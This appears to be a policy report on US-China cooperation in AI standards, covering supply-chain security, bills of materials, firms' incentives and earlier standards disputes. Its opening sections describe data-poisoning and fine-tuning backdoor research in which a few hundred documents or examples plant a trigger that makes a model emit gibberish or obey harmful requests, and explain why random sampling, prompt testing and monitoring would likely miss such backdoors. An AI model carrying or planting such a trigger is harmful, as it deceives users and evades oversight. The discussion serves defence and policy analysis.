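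The Chinese chatbot standard has assessors check a random sample of at least 4,000 documents by hand. If the 260 billion tokens consisted of documents averaging 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million documents, and the chance that the sample contained one of the 250 poisoned ones would be roughly 4,000 × 250 / 260 million, or about 0.4 percent. Even if the sample contained one, the assessors would have to recognize a page that ends in nonsense as a problem, and nonsense isn't among the risks that the standard lists. The standard tolerates up to 4 percent of bad items, which is reasonable for offensive content, where the harm grows with the amount, but gives almost no protection against this kind of attack.

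Fine-tuning has the same weakness, which matters more directly to the bank. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with examples that taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the training set was small or a hundred times larger. The bank's hash of its public dataset would confirm that it had the same copy as everyone else, even if that copy contained poisoned examples.

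There are good reasons not to expect disaster from this. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team didn't show that 250 documents could teach a large model something subtler, such as approving certain loans. The commercial models of 2026 also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Safety training after the main run may weaken some backdoors. In the team's tests, training on examples of the model ignoring the trigger helped a lot, but the developer has to know or guess the trigger to write those examples. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters, which may well be the hardest part.

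### What the other tools can still do

The WDTA's April standard asks for tests of poisoning and backdoors. According to CSA GCR's summary, a company should test for poisoned training data when it fine-tunes a model, and the finished model should be able to withstand backdoor attacks. But testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger phrase have almost no chance of typing it by accident, so the 1,000 test prompts that Ant's authors recommend would very probably miss it. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise describes backdoors that "remain undetectable in standard quality assessments".

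Zero trust is more useful here because it doesn't require the bank to find the flaw. If the assistant can see only one customer's account at a time and can't move money without separate approval, a hidden trigger can do only limited damage. Monitoring can also help. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which system functions a model normally calls during testing, so that an unexpected attempt to open files or contact an outside server stands out later. This would probably catch a backdoor that steals data. It would miss one that gives slightly bad financial advice, because that assistant would make the same calls as one without a backdoor.

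The file checks don't work if the bank rents a model instead of downloading it, because the bank only sends questions to a provider's server and gets answers back, so it has no file to fingerprint. *From Models to Services* (2026) compares existing frameworks for this kind of service, including NIST's, ISO's management standard for AI, the EU's AI Act and the Chinese chatbot standard. None of them requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request, even though some services run a different model from the one they advertise. A bank could pay for a strong, tested model and receive a cheaper one, and it might never find out that its bill of materials lists the wrong product.

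AI-STR-03's aims also leave out what a model is capable of. All five concern whether the system works as intended and is protected from interference. A model that could help a stranger break into a hospital's computers would satisfy them if it were genuine, available, confidential where necessary, controllable by its owner and reliable. If the model were open-weight, good signatures would even help the stranger confirm that it was genuine. A security standard doesn't have to solve this problem, but the word "safety" in the name of the WDTA's AI STR series could lead a buyer to think that this one does.

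### What the joint text adds

The Coalition for Secure AI's controls date from June 2025, nine months after AI-STR-03. They divide the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure, which is close to the WDTA's five layers with the network and system layers merged. They are much more specific than anything in CSA GCR's summary, especially about data. Under the controls, developers should keep a manifest with each source's exact version and origin, a fingerprint of its contents, statistics about it and every change made to it. The manifest should also cover testing and fine-tuning data, which could let an outsider audit the data.

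The coalition also wants developers to protect the mix of their training data. A developer might draw 80 percent of its training text from highly trusted sources, 15 percent from trusted news and 5 percent from forums. Someone who secretly changed those proportions could shift the model's views without adding any false documents, so developers should record the proportions cryptographically. They should also sign each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model during training, and verify it before the next stage begins. If someone later discovered a backdoor, these records would give the developer a decent chance of tracing it to its source. They would not have kept the poisoned web page out, because its fingerprint would have been correct.

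The security non-profit OWASP publishes CycloneDX, a format for bills of materials. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* explains how to use it for AI. The format has entries for models and datasets as well as ordinary software. Each entry can include a supplier, a version, fingerprints and a link to the component it came from, so the bank's table above would fit into it easily. A model's entry can also describe its training datasets, performance and known limitations. CycloneDX has supported machine learning since 2023, so the bill of materials in AI-STR-03 was already an established idea when the WDTA adopted it.

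A common format is very useful when the supplier and buyer are in different countries. If a developer in Hangzhou sends a bill of materials as a PDF and the bank's software requires CycloneDX, somebody at the bank has to retype it, and probably nobody will. CSA GCR's summary doesn't mention a format. If the full standard also leaves the choice open, two companies could both comply and still be unable to read each other's files. Bills of materials have other problems too. Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili (2026) reviewed research and industry practice and concluded that four gaps still limit how usable and reliable the current frameworks are.

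The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials in May 2026, building on a 2025 outline. According to *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the AI version goes beyond ordinary software to cover a model's origin, training data, performance, security properties and the infrastructure it depends on. The elements aren't mandatory. China isn't in the G7, so its government didn't represent the Chinese developers of many of the most popular open-weight models in this work.

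NIST's own profile for developing AI models securely is meant for producers of models, producers of systems that use them, and organisations that buy those systems. That division suits the bank's problem well because it separates what the Chinese developer must do from what the bank can do for itself. CSA GCR's summary, by contrast, mainly describes AI-STR-03 as a tool for model developers.

AI-STR-03 doesn't seem to add much technically. Its main tools already existed, and later guidance describes them in more detail. But it combines technical measures with organisational and compliance requirements in one document, which experts from both countries had at least reviewed before the G7 or the Coalition for Secure AI published their guidance. An American bank that asked a Chinese developer for an AI bill of materials could point to a text that Ant, Baidu and Tencent staff worked on, which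 should be an easier request than one based on G7 guidance.

Signatures and fingerprints are also unusually well suited to companies that distrust each other. The bank can run the calculation itself to confirm that its file is the one the developer signed, without having to trust the developer, the WDTA or anyone's certificate. If Chinese developers routinely signed their models and published bills of materials that American software could read, buyers could catch many swapped files with very little effort. The bank would still have to rely on the developer's account of the training data, where a few hundred documents can be enough to compromise a model.

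## Why would firms from rival countries write rules together?

Ant put 17 people on a testing standard, and employees of Nvidia and Meta reviewed it. Signatures that anyone can check make this kind of cooperation easier, but companies still need a reason to take part. These companies have said little about theirs, so most of the evidence comes from research on other industries and from the deals that AI companies have made since.

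Blind and Mangelsdorf (2016), in *Motives to standardize*, studied why German manufacturers of machinery and electrical equipment join standards bodies. Using factor analysis, which groups survey answers that tend to go together, they found five motives: pursuing the company's own interests, solving technical problems, seeking knowledge, influencing regulation and gaining access to markets. AI companies differ a lot from machinery makers, but all five motives could plausibly apply to them too.

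### The same components

AI companies in both countries use much of the same open-source software, so a poisoned library like LiteLLM could hit a bank in Ohio and an insurer in Shenzhen on the same day. They also increasingly share models. Amazon's cloud service offers GLM-5.3 from the Chinese startup Zhipu AI, and Microsoft's offers DeepSeek's R1, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper. Global Times also cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen, alongside other models, to train a system code-named Avocado. If someone had poisoned Zhipu's training data, Amazon's customers would be among those harmed, and they would complain to Amazon.

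This common exposure persists through considerable political hostility. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room to cooperate on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and accusations of AI theft. But the exposure explains why American firms cooperate better in 2026 than in 2024. DeepSeek released R1 only in January 2025, four months after the supply-chain standard, so in 2024 the shared components were mostly libraries and datasets.

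### Sales in other countries

Companies that sell abroad take part in standards work more often. Wakke, Blind and de Vries looked at 5,812 Dutch service companies, of which only 174 took part in the work of the national standards body. Exporters, larger companies and those with their own research were more likely to take part. *Driving forces for standardization at standardization development organizations* found that, among 19 German sectors, the export-intensive ones also tended to standardise more. These are correlations, and a large, sophisticated company may both export and join committees without one causing the other.

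There is good reason to expect a causal link, though. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, describe national product standards as one of the most important non-tariff barriers to trade. A bank in Jakarta choosing between an American and a Chinese model can't inspect either very well. If it accepts a shared standard, both suppliers can compete for its business with the same test report.

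World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where these are suitable, so a clause that an engineer gets into an ISO text could end up in the laws of dozens of countries. A WDTA text probably wouldn't count as an international standard under those rules, so firms would have less to gain from shaping it.

### One test instead of ten

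A hypothetical company that sells in ten countries, each with its own $300,000 AI test, would pay $3 million for testing, but only $300,000 if all ten accepted one test. *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), an opinion column by Zhang Yue in Yicai Global, makes the same argument about the two largest AI powers. Zhang wants them to recognise each other's standards for watermarking, labels on AI-generated content, privacy protection and safety testing.

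Shared standards reduce testing only if governments accept the results. No named regulator backs the WDTA's certificates, so for now a company that earns one has taken an extra test. The companies may be hoping that regulators will eventually accept the certificates, but this motive can't have been strong in 2024.

### Reputation

Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, compare the problem to aviation software, which passengers can't evaluate (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019). A certificate or a place on a list of contributors can therefore be valuable to a company as a sign that it is careful.

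A good grade is a reliable sign of care only if careless companies find it harder to get. The top grade in Ant's testing standard isn't a reliable sign, because a typical model earns it. A company with that grade still benefits when buyers don't read the scoring rules, and most won't.

### A hand in the text

The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, tells new members that they can "directly shape emerging standards". Ant joined as a Gold member in October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), by which time the foundation had 305 members. NIST joined in the same quarter as a non-voting associate member.

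Firms benefit from drafting a standard because they can fit it to what they already do. Ant's testing standard presumably resembles how Ant already tested its models, so a competitor with different methods would have to change more to comply.

The foundation also shows how joining early can determine who has influence. TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)* lists eight founding members in the top tier, Platinum. All are American, and the foundation limits Platinum to eight members, so Huawei, Alibaba and Ant can't rise above Gold unless a Platinum member leaves or the limit changes.

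### Heading off stricter law

Blind and Mangelsdorf found that the German companies they studied had a particularly strong interest in "industry-friendly" regulation, which they can get through standards. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to pre-empt government regulation. A company can use a voluntary standard to argue that no law is needed. If there is a law, the standard can also supply its wording, because officials who must write a technical rule quickly often start from competent text that already exists.

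When companies help write their own rules, it can lead to capture, in which a rule ends up serving the companies it was meant to restrain. This can happen without bad faith, because most people who know how to test a large language model work for companies that make or use one. American and Chinese firms that compete for customers can still share an interest in such rules, since both would prefer a mild test to a strict one and both can afford fixed costs that smaller developers can't. An audit that costs $200,000 is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales and 10 percent for one with $2 million.

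The WDTA seems poorly suited to this purpose, however. A company that hoped to soften an American state law would do better to work through NIST or ISO, whose texts legislators know. Pre-emption is probably a stronger motive for joining those bodies than for reviewing a WDTA draft.

### The price of a reviewer

Even a weak motive could justify reviewing a draft, because a review costs a company little. If an engineer costs an employer $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day, four days spent reading a draft and commenting on it cost $8,000. The Agentic AI Foundation's fee table lists Gold dues of $200,000 for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation and $220,000 for others. Those dues would pay for at least 25 such reviews.

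The employer may not have made a decision. An engineer who works on attacks against language models has personal reasons to read a rival's list of them and to meet the people who wrote it. Curiosity and the small commitment required probably explain most of the American reviewers' participation in 2024. Ant's 17 lead authors must have required a much larger commitment, even if some of them did little.

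### What each side wants from the other

Chinese developers need foreign customers to trust them, and many don't. In October 2026, Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek's products. Three weeks earlier, Amazon had put Zhipu's model on its cloud. Global Times' *China-US co-op promising in tech, risk management* reports Zhipu as saying that Amazon shares revenue with it based on use, and that it has similar deals with several other overseas cloud providers. Zhipu can therefore earn more if foreign companies stop worrying about Chinese models, and a standard written with American companies could help.

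In the same article, the researcher Chen Jing says commercial interests give cooperation "resilience beyond political cycles". The DeepSeek order is a fair counterexample, since it shows that a government can close part of a market overnight. Global Times has an obvious interest in presenting cooperation as natural, but the deals are real.

American companies' interests depend on what they sell. Cloud providers and software firms want cheap models. Global Times puts the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.96 per million output tokens, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Chipmakers want Chinese buyers. Intel and Qualcomm exhibited at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. Qualcomm also signed a cross-licence with Huawei that covers patents in AI and other fields. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly with Chinese developers, so they have less to gain from making Chinese models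 look safe. Cloud providers and chipmakers would therefore be the steadier American partners in joint standards.

### Agreeing on a format

These motives explain why a company would join a standards committee, but not whether it would follow the standards the committee writes. Game theory can show when following them is in the company's interest. Each of the three games below has one American and one Chinese firm, and all the numbers are invented.

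In the first game, the firms choose a format for their bills of materials. If both choose format A, the American firm gains 3 and the Chinese firm 2, because the American firm built its tools around A. If both choose B, the American firm gains 2 and the Chinese firm 3. If they choose different formats, each gains only 1, since staff have to convert the files by hand.

Once both use A, the Chinese firm would still prefer B, but switching alone would cut its gain from 2 to 1. In *Coordination and collaboration*, an article on why states form international regimes (sets of shared rules), Stein (1982) calls this kind of arrangement self-enforcing. He reserves the term for cases where a party that breaks away loses immediately, and loses because of the break itself rather than other people's retaliation. Such losses are partly why telecom operators follow the ITU's non-binding standards.

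The hard part is choosing which format to share. Suppose the firms can't talk, and each picks its own favourite two times out of three. Neither could then do better by changing only its own behaviour. They end up with different formats five times out of nine, and each gains about 1.67 on average. A firm that accepted the other's favourite at the start would get 2.

Researchers disagree about which side gives in. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner (1991) argues that disputes over global communications were about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The frontier is the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which here means both sides using A or both using B. He thinks the relative power of states decided most of these disputes. No state could settle radio spectrum and telecommunications issues alone, so states built common rules and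 changed them as power shifted.

Mattli and Büthe start from the same game but give less weight to power. They think much depends on how well a country's own standards system fits the international one, because that influences whether its firms move first or have to adapt to someone else's choice. They consider the fit largely an accident of history. In their later book *The New Global Rulers*, which is based on business surveys, they conclude that influence comes from providing timely information and speaking with one voice, rather than from a state's economic power.

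The AI cases don't settle this argument yet. Anthropic created MCP, and Chinese companies joined the foundation after American companies had filled the top tier. That fits Krasner, since American AI companies are powerful, but it also fits the explanation that Anthropic was simply early. Ant's testing standard is better evidence for Büthe and Mattli, because a well-organised team arrived with a full draft and got its own attack categories published, though its draft doesn't seem to have faced a rival.

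Either way, Huawei and Alibaba are better off with an American protocol than with none. They can also win on other formats. In October 2026 the foundation took on OpenAI's Open Responses, which handles communication between applications and models, and Alibaba's OpenSandbox, which isolates running agents. If two formats each have the payoffs above and each firm gets its way on one, both end up with 5. A large membership needn't be a problem either. Mattli and Büthe cite the political scientist Duncan Snidal, who found that extra players hinder coordination much less than they hinder games like the third one below.

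### Checking shared components

Now suppose that both firms rely on the same components and each must decide whether to check them. An incident costs each firm 100. The chance of one is 2 percent if both check and 10 percent otherwise, because an attacker can get in through a firm that doesn't check. Checking costs 5.

| Expected cost (American firm, Chinese firm) | Chinese firm checks | Chinese firm doesn't check |
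|---|---|---|
| American firm checks | 7, 7 | 15, 10 |
| American firm doesn't check | 10, 15 | 10, 10 |

If both firms check, each pays 5 for the check and an expected 2 for incidents. Neither wants to stop, because stopping would raise its cost from 7 to 10. But if neither checks, neither wants to start, because checking alone would cost it 15. Both situations are stable, so the firms could stay in the worse one indefinitely even though they agree about which is better.

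Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) found the same pattern among identical firms. Across a wide range of costs and risks, either all of them invest in protection or none do. Its first example was airline security, where an airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in an unscreened bag transferred from another airline.

If a firm thinks the other will check with probability *p*, checking costs it 15 − 8*p* on average and not checking costs 10, so checking is worthwhile when *p* is above 62.5 percent. A standard could give each firm good evidence that the other checks. It could also make checking cheaper. If checking cost 1 instead of 5, a firm would need to be only 12.5 percent confident that the other checks. Automatic signature checks come close to this lower cost.

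Neither way involves punishment. In a note, Stein describes "assurance regimes", such as extradition treaties, which work by letting each side know what the others want. A WDTA certificate could do the same for component checks, if the firm receiving it believed the checks had actually been done.

The outcome depends heavily on the numbers. In practice, a firm that checks alone usually gets some protection. If its own check cut its risk to 4 percent, it would pay 9 and would check regardless of what its rival did. The bank that verifies a model file is in roughly this position, and it needs a standard only to read the supplier's signature. If one firm's findings protected both, as published security warnings often do, each firm would hope that the other did the work. A lone checker would pay 7 and its rival only 2. The firms would then need a rule for dividing the checking, which is harder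 to agree on than a rule that everyone should check.

### Delaying a release

In the third game, both firms have a new model almost ready and could spend another month testing it.

| Gain (American firm, Chinese firm) | Chinese firm delays | Chinese firm ships now |
|---|---|---|
| American firm delays | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| American firm ships now | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the Chinese firm delays, the American firm gains 4 by shipping and 3 by delaying. If the Chinese firm ships, the American firm gains 2 by shipping and 1 by delaying. The American firm does better by shipping in both cases, and so does its rival. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms ship and gain 2 each, although each would gain 3 if both delayed.

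Askell and colleagues analyse AI development with a general version of this table. A firm should cooperate if it expects to gain more by cooperating than by defecting, given the chance that the other firm cooperates. They identify five things that make cooperation more likely: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a small gain for a firm that defects alone, and a large shared loss if everyone defects.

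With the numbers above, trust alone doesn't help. If the American firm thinks its rival will delay with probability *p*, it expects 1 + 2*p* from delaying and 2 + 2*p* from shipping. Shipping is better by 1, however much the firm trusts its rival. According to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem. Removing that suspicion would help with component checks, but it wouldn't by itself stop either firm from shipping early.

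Subtracting slightly more than 1 from the payoff of any firm that shipped without the extra testing would make delay the better choice whatever the rival did. Stein distinguishes coordination, which conventions can sustain, from collaboration, which requires ways to monitor cheating and ensure compliance. The 2024 standards did not call for a delay, and they included no way to monitor or enforce a commitment that demanding.

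Firms can keep an agreement without a penalty for breaking it if they expect to compete again. Suppose that both firms delay releases for testing until one breaks the agreement, after which neither ever delays again. Breaking it gains a firm 1 unit now and loses it 1 unit in every later round. The agreement holds if, after each release, the chance of another comparable contest is at least 50 percent, so that the firms expect at least one more round on average. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the chance must be at least about 71 percent. Companies release models often, so this may be realistic, but a firm can't easily see how long its rival tested a model.

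Askell and colleagues are fairly hopeful that repeated rounds can encourage cooperation, although they warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. Stein is more sceptical. He argues that because states can disappear and the stakes are so high, fear of exploitation will lead them to defect unless they have a formal agreement. His argument applies less to a company like Google, which can survive losing one round, but it applies more if the company's executives, or the government behind them, believe that one model could decide the contest.

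The figure of 4 for shipping alone may also be wrong. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of being first may be weak, since late arrivals can learn from the leader and avoid its mistakes. If shipping alone brought only 2.5, the game would resemble the checking game, and a firm would delay once it was more than two-thirds confident that its rival would delay too. Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies can restrain themselves is about this number, which nobody has measured well.

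Cooperation in these games benefits the firms, but not necessarily anyone else. Stein points out that oligopolists who fix prices have escaped a prisoner's dilemma at the public's expense. An agreement between large AI companies to delay releases could make models safer or just keep prices high, and competition authorities would be right to ask which it does.

### Telling the motives apart

A sceptic could still argue that companies join standards bodies mainly to look responsible or to get in their rivals' way. The evidence so far is mixed. Ant has behaved like a company that cares about its image, for instance by publicising a certificate without the score. The American companies barely mentioned the 2024 standards, which would be odd if they wanted good publicity. But a company can seek publicity and still use the standards, so publicity alone proves little. A better test is whether a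 company follows clauses that its customers never see, and whether it publishes bad results.

A company's attempts to obstruct a standard would appear in its comments and ballots. It might ask for repeated delays, vote against a nearly finished text, or push for requirements that only its own patented method could meet. If the WDTA published its reviewers' comments and the changes that followed, readers would learn more about the companies' motives than from any statement the companies made.

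Pre-emption should be easier to detect, because lobbying leaves a public trail. It matters whether a company cites a voluntary standard as a reason to reject a bill, and whether it keeps working on the standard after the bill has failed. A company that wanted to test for longer but feared losing customers would have good reason to ask for a law that bound its rivals too. Askell and colleagues cite the example of Microsoft, which in 2018 called for regulation of facial recognition that would require companies to invest in reducing the technology's risks. A company that praises a voluntary rule and then opposes the same rule in a bill might have sound objections to how the government would enforce it. Otherwise, the company probably valued the rule because it could ignore it.

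## What happened in earlier standards work between American and Chinese firms?

The numbers in those three games were invented, but American and Chinese firms have in fact written standards together and fought over them. Their experience covers wireless internet security, mobile telephony, the ISO/IEC committee on AI and, most recently, the protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other.

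### Wi-Fi against WAPI

Wi-Fi's original security scheme, WEP, used a short 40-bit key that everyone on a network shared, and attackers could easily break it. In August 2001 China's Ministry of Information Industry set up a group of 26 members, including Huawei, Lenovo and the computer maker Founder, to write a better scheme. The result, WAPI, became a pair of Chinese national standards in May 2003, according to *WAPI* (Gao, 2008), a case history based partly on interviews at the ministry and at Huawei.

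On 26 November 2003, the Chinese authorities announced a ban, effective 1 December, on the production, import and sale of wireless equipment that didn't comply with WAPI. They also treated the WAPI algorithm as a state secret and licensed it to only 11 Chinese companies. A foreign company that wanted to sell in China had to sign a manufacturing agreement with one of the 11, some of which were its competitors. Broadcom, then the largest maker of wireless chips, feared this would expose its designs.

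Gao rates WAPI as technically more advanced than the American-led alternative because WAPI used elliptic curves and the alternative used a symmetric cipher. That comparison is shaky, since WAPI also used a block cipher, which is symmetric. Outsiders also couldn't judge WAPI's cipher because they weren't allowed to see it.

The foreign companies got a grace period until June 2004 and used it to organise opposition. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry's trade group, threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China. Intel announced that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips, and a Chinese official confirmed that the royalties were more than Intel would accept. Three senior members of the US government, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to two Chinese vice premiers. Only Founder had certified WAPI products. Its access points didn't work with existing Wi-Fi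 and cost too much to make, so China had no substitute for the equipment it was about to ban.

The two governments settled the matter at a trade meeting in April 2004. China suspended the requirement indefinitely and agreed to take part in international work on wireless encryption. In return, the United States promised to relax some high-tech export restrictions and to support China's bid for "market economy" status at the World Trade Organization.

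China then submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC, where it competed with 802.11i, the IEEE's fix for Wi-Fi security. Three of the five Chinese delegates to a November 2004 meeting in Florida couldn't get US visas. The organisers of the next meeting, in Frankfurt, took WAPI off the agenda, and the Chinese delegation walked out. In the March 2006 vote, 24 of 31 countries supported 802.11i and 8 of 30 supported WAPI. Some opponents of WAPI said they couldn't rule out a backdoor in its undisclosed algorithm, and others objected that it was incompatible with existing equipment.

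China complained of unfair treatment, with some justification given the problems with visas and the agenda. Some ISO members also noticed heavy lobbying by the IEEE during the ballot. But the IEEE had offered in November 2003 to build WAPI into its own standard, and Chinese and IEEE experts had met in Beijing in August 2005 to try to merge the two, without success. InformationWeek reported that the IEEE's offer still stood after the ballot.

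Makers of Wi-Fi equipment gained most, while the Chinese firms that had spent years on WAPI were left with government buyers, whom Beijing told to favour domestic wireless technology. Ordinary users did fairly well, because the winning standard used 128-bit encryption and fixed the weaknesses that had started the dispute. From March 2006, the Wi-Fi Alliance required every new product with its logo to support that encryption, so manufacturers adopted it in order to sell compatible devices.

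### Huawei and the 5G standard

3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies, writes the specifications that let one company's phone work on another company's network. A company whose patented method gets into a specification can collect royalties from everyone who builds to that specification, so companies send large teams to 3GPP.

Huawei's team has been the largest. By the consultancy ABI Research's count, reproduced in IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023), Huawei made 43,753 contributions to the 5G work, of which 15,266 (about 35 percent) were approved. Qualcomm had 5,523 of 18,471 approved (about 30 percent), and Intel 2,151 of 10,770 (about 20 percent). ABI warns against ranking companies by these counts alone, which is sensible, since one contribution may correct a cross-reference while another defines how a phone finds a network.

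Chinese organisations have also taken more of the leading posts. In October 2021 they held 20 posts as chair or vice-chair and American organisations held 12, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. China's share had risen to 36 percent, from 19 percent in 2017. However, *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), a chapter in an academic book, found that Chinese people made up a smaller share of working-group chairs than of meeting attendees. The two counts differ in method, because SESEC includes vice-chairs and classifies posts by the organisation's country, and neither shows that a chair swayed a decision.

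On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List. Companies need a licence to send a listed firm any goods, software or technical information that US export rules cover, and an email or a conversation can count as an export.

Six days later the IEEE, which is registered in New York and so must obey American law, barred Huawei employees from peer review and some editing. The ban affected journals and conferences rather than standards, but it alarmed Chinese engineers generally. The China Computer Federation said it would suspend its dealings with the IEEE, as Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees* reported. In *A message from the IEEE President* (2019), Moura explained that the IEEE had wanted to protect its volunteers from heavy penalties and had asked Washington what the rules required.

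The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, after 11 days. Under the new guidance from IEEE (2019), Huawei employees could review papers, speak at open conferences and join technical mailing lists if the lists were open or had a public archive. The IEEE advised asking a lawyer about private technical conversations.

Huawei stayed in 3GPP throughout, but its work there didn't protect its sales. The United States has spent more than $5 billion compensating smaller telecom companies for removing Chinese equipment, according to *US Officials Want Allied Control Over 6G* (Neenan, 2026). An AI company could also help write a standard and still have no access to the market.

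American officials are now preparing for 6G, which operators expect to deploy around 2030. In July 2026 the United States and 24 other governments signed NTIA's *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026). By October the group had 27 members, and Deputy Commerce Secretary Paul Dabbar wanted them to adopt common standards so that their suppliers could match the scale of Chinese ones (Keith, 2026, *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment*). The initiative runs alongside 3GPP and doesn't replace it (IEEE ComSoc, 2026, *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence*).

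Companies could also split the 6G standard without government involvement. By August, engineers in 3GPP had sorted their proposals for the core of the network into three rival designs, which differ partly in how deeply they build in AI. Báo Mới's *Tiêu chuẩn 6G toàn cầu trước nguy cơ chia rẽ* reports that 17 large operators, many still paying for 5G, have asked for a design that doesn't force them to replace their existing networks.

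### What American firms may share

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has changed its rules on standards work several times since it listed Huawei.

| From | What American firms could share with listed firms | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Whatever 5G work in a recognised standards body required | Temporary, and for Huawei only |
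| August 2019 | What general exemptions allowed, such as public information | No permission specific to standards |
| June 2020 | Low-level technology, in bodies that met a formal definition | Huawei and its affiliates only |
| September 2022 | Also some encryption technology, for standards meant for publication | Left out firms restricted under other provisions |
| July 2024 | Similar items, whoever is in the room | Advanced technology stays controlled |

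The temporary licence covering Huawei ran until August 2020, but it allowed standards work for only three months. For about ten months after that, American engineers at 5G meetings had to work out whether each technical remark counted as public information. BIS gives most of this history in its July 2024 rule, *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, but omits the three-month limit. That limit is reported in *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Technology to Huawei*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

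According to BIS, American companies stopped sharing information in standards bodies because listed firms were present, and the bodies began to avoid meeting in the United States. The 2020 rule didn't solve this, partly because it covered only Huawei. The 2022 rule covered more firms, but not the more than 400 others that BIS had by then restricted under different provisions. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed firm might attend. Another warned that listed companies that couldn't take part might stop reporting the security flaws they found, which is the most worrying risk for AI because its systems share components.

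BIS relied heavily on what the industry told it, and received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule, mostly from organisations that wanted more freedom. The ABI totals can't show whether American contributions fell after 2019. The chilling effect was probably real, but nobody seems to have measured it well.

Under the July 2024 version, the export rules don't apply, even when a listed firm takes part, if two conditions hold. The technology or software must fall in a low-level category, which covers many ordinary commercial items, or concern cryptography. The work must also be for a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish. Testing a product against the standard also counts as standards work. The text in force in August 2026 was the same, except that BIS had added some spacecraft technology in October 2024.

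An American engineer could therefore explain a format for bills of materials, or a method for signing model files, to a colleague from Huawei, but a committee's request didn't permit the engineer to hand over design data for an advanced AI chip. BIS reasoned in its 2022 announcement that publication reduces the danger of an unwanted transfer, since everyone will see the result anyway.

The 2024 rule came out seven weeks before the WDTA's supply-chain standard. The two April standards were published under the narrower 2022 rules, when Ant was already listing Huawei as a WDTA member, so any lawyers the American reviewers consulted would have had a real question to answer. A standards body may charge for its text or limit it to members without losing the exemption, as long as anyone interested can pay or join. The WDTA therefore has both a legal and a practical reason to make the full text of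 its standards easy to get.

### The ISO/IEC committee on AI

SC 42 has involved both countries from the start. Its secretariat is American, but it first met in Beijing, in April 2018, and its first chairman, Wael William Diab, was an American nominee who worked for Huawei. The other members can outvote the United States and China even when the two agree.

The number of technical committee secretariats China holds in ISO and IEC rose by nearly 70 percent in a decade, according to *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, though Chinese leadership posts overall seem to have grown little. A secretariat organises the committee's work and is supposed to stay neutral, so the increase gives China less power over the text of standards than it might appear to.

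The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company seeking certification first decides which of its AI activities to include, then assesses the risks to itself and the effects on other people and chooses measures to deal with them. It must explain which of the standard's listed controls it has applied and why it has left others out, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor checks that it has done all this.

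The auditor of the bank with the chatbot would ask who approved the model, how the bank looked for possible harm to customers, and what it did about the problems it found. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a maximum failure rate for the model, so two banks that accept very different levels of risk could both pass.

Like Ant's testing standard, ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open what counts as harmful, and this flexibility makes agreement easy. China has adopted it as a national standard, GB/T 45081-2024, and Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic have both obtained certificates. There has been more friction over political subjects. The academic chapter on ICT standards notes unease about the leading role of Chinese companies in international standards for facial recognition.

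Large companies gain more from ISO/IEC 42001 than small ones because they already have compliance departments. Political disputes have mostly not affected it, probably because neither side has to give up much for it. It may still do some good, since a company that has never written down who can stop a launch will have to do so.

### Protocols for AI agents

An AI assistant that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can check a calendar through a server, a small program run by the calendar's owner. The server describes what it can do in MCP's format, and the assistant reads the description and sends a request. The server then returns the answer. Connecting ten AI applications to twenty tools could require up to 200 separate connectors without a shared format, but with MCP each application and tool needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 30 implementations.

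Agent2Agent does a similar job between agents. One agent publishes a description of its skills, which another agent uses to send it a task and track the progress. Google introduced the protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The project's founding companies included Amazon, Microsoft, Cisco and the German firm SAP, but no Chinese company.

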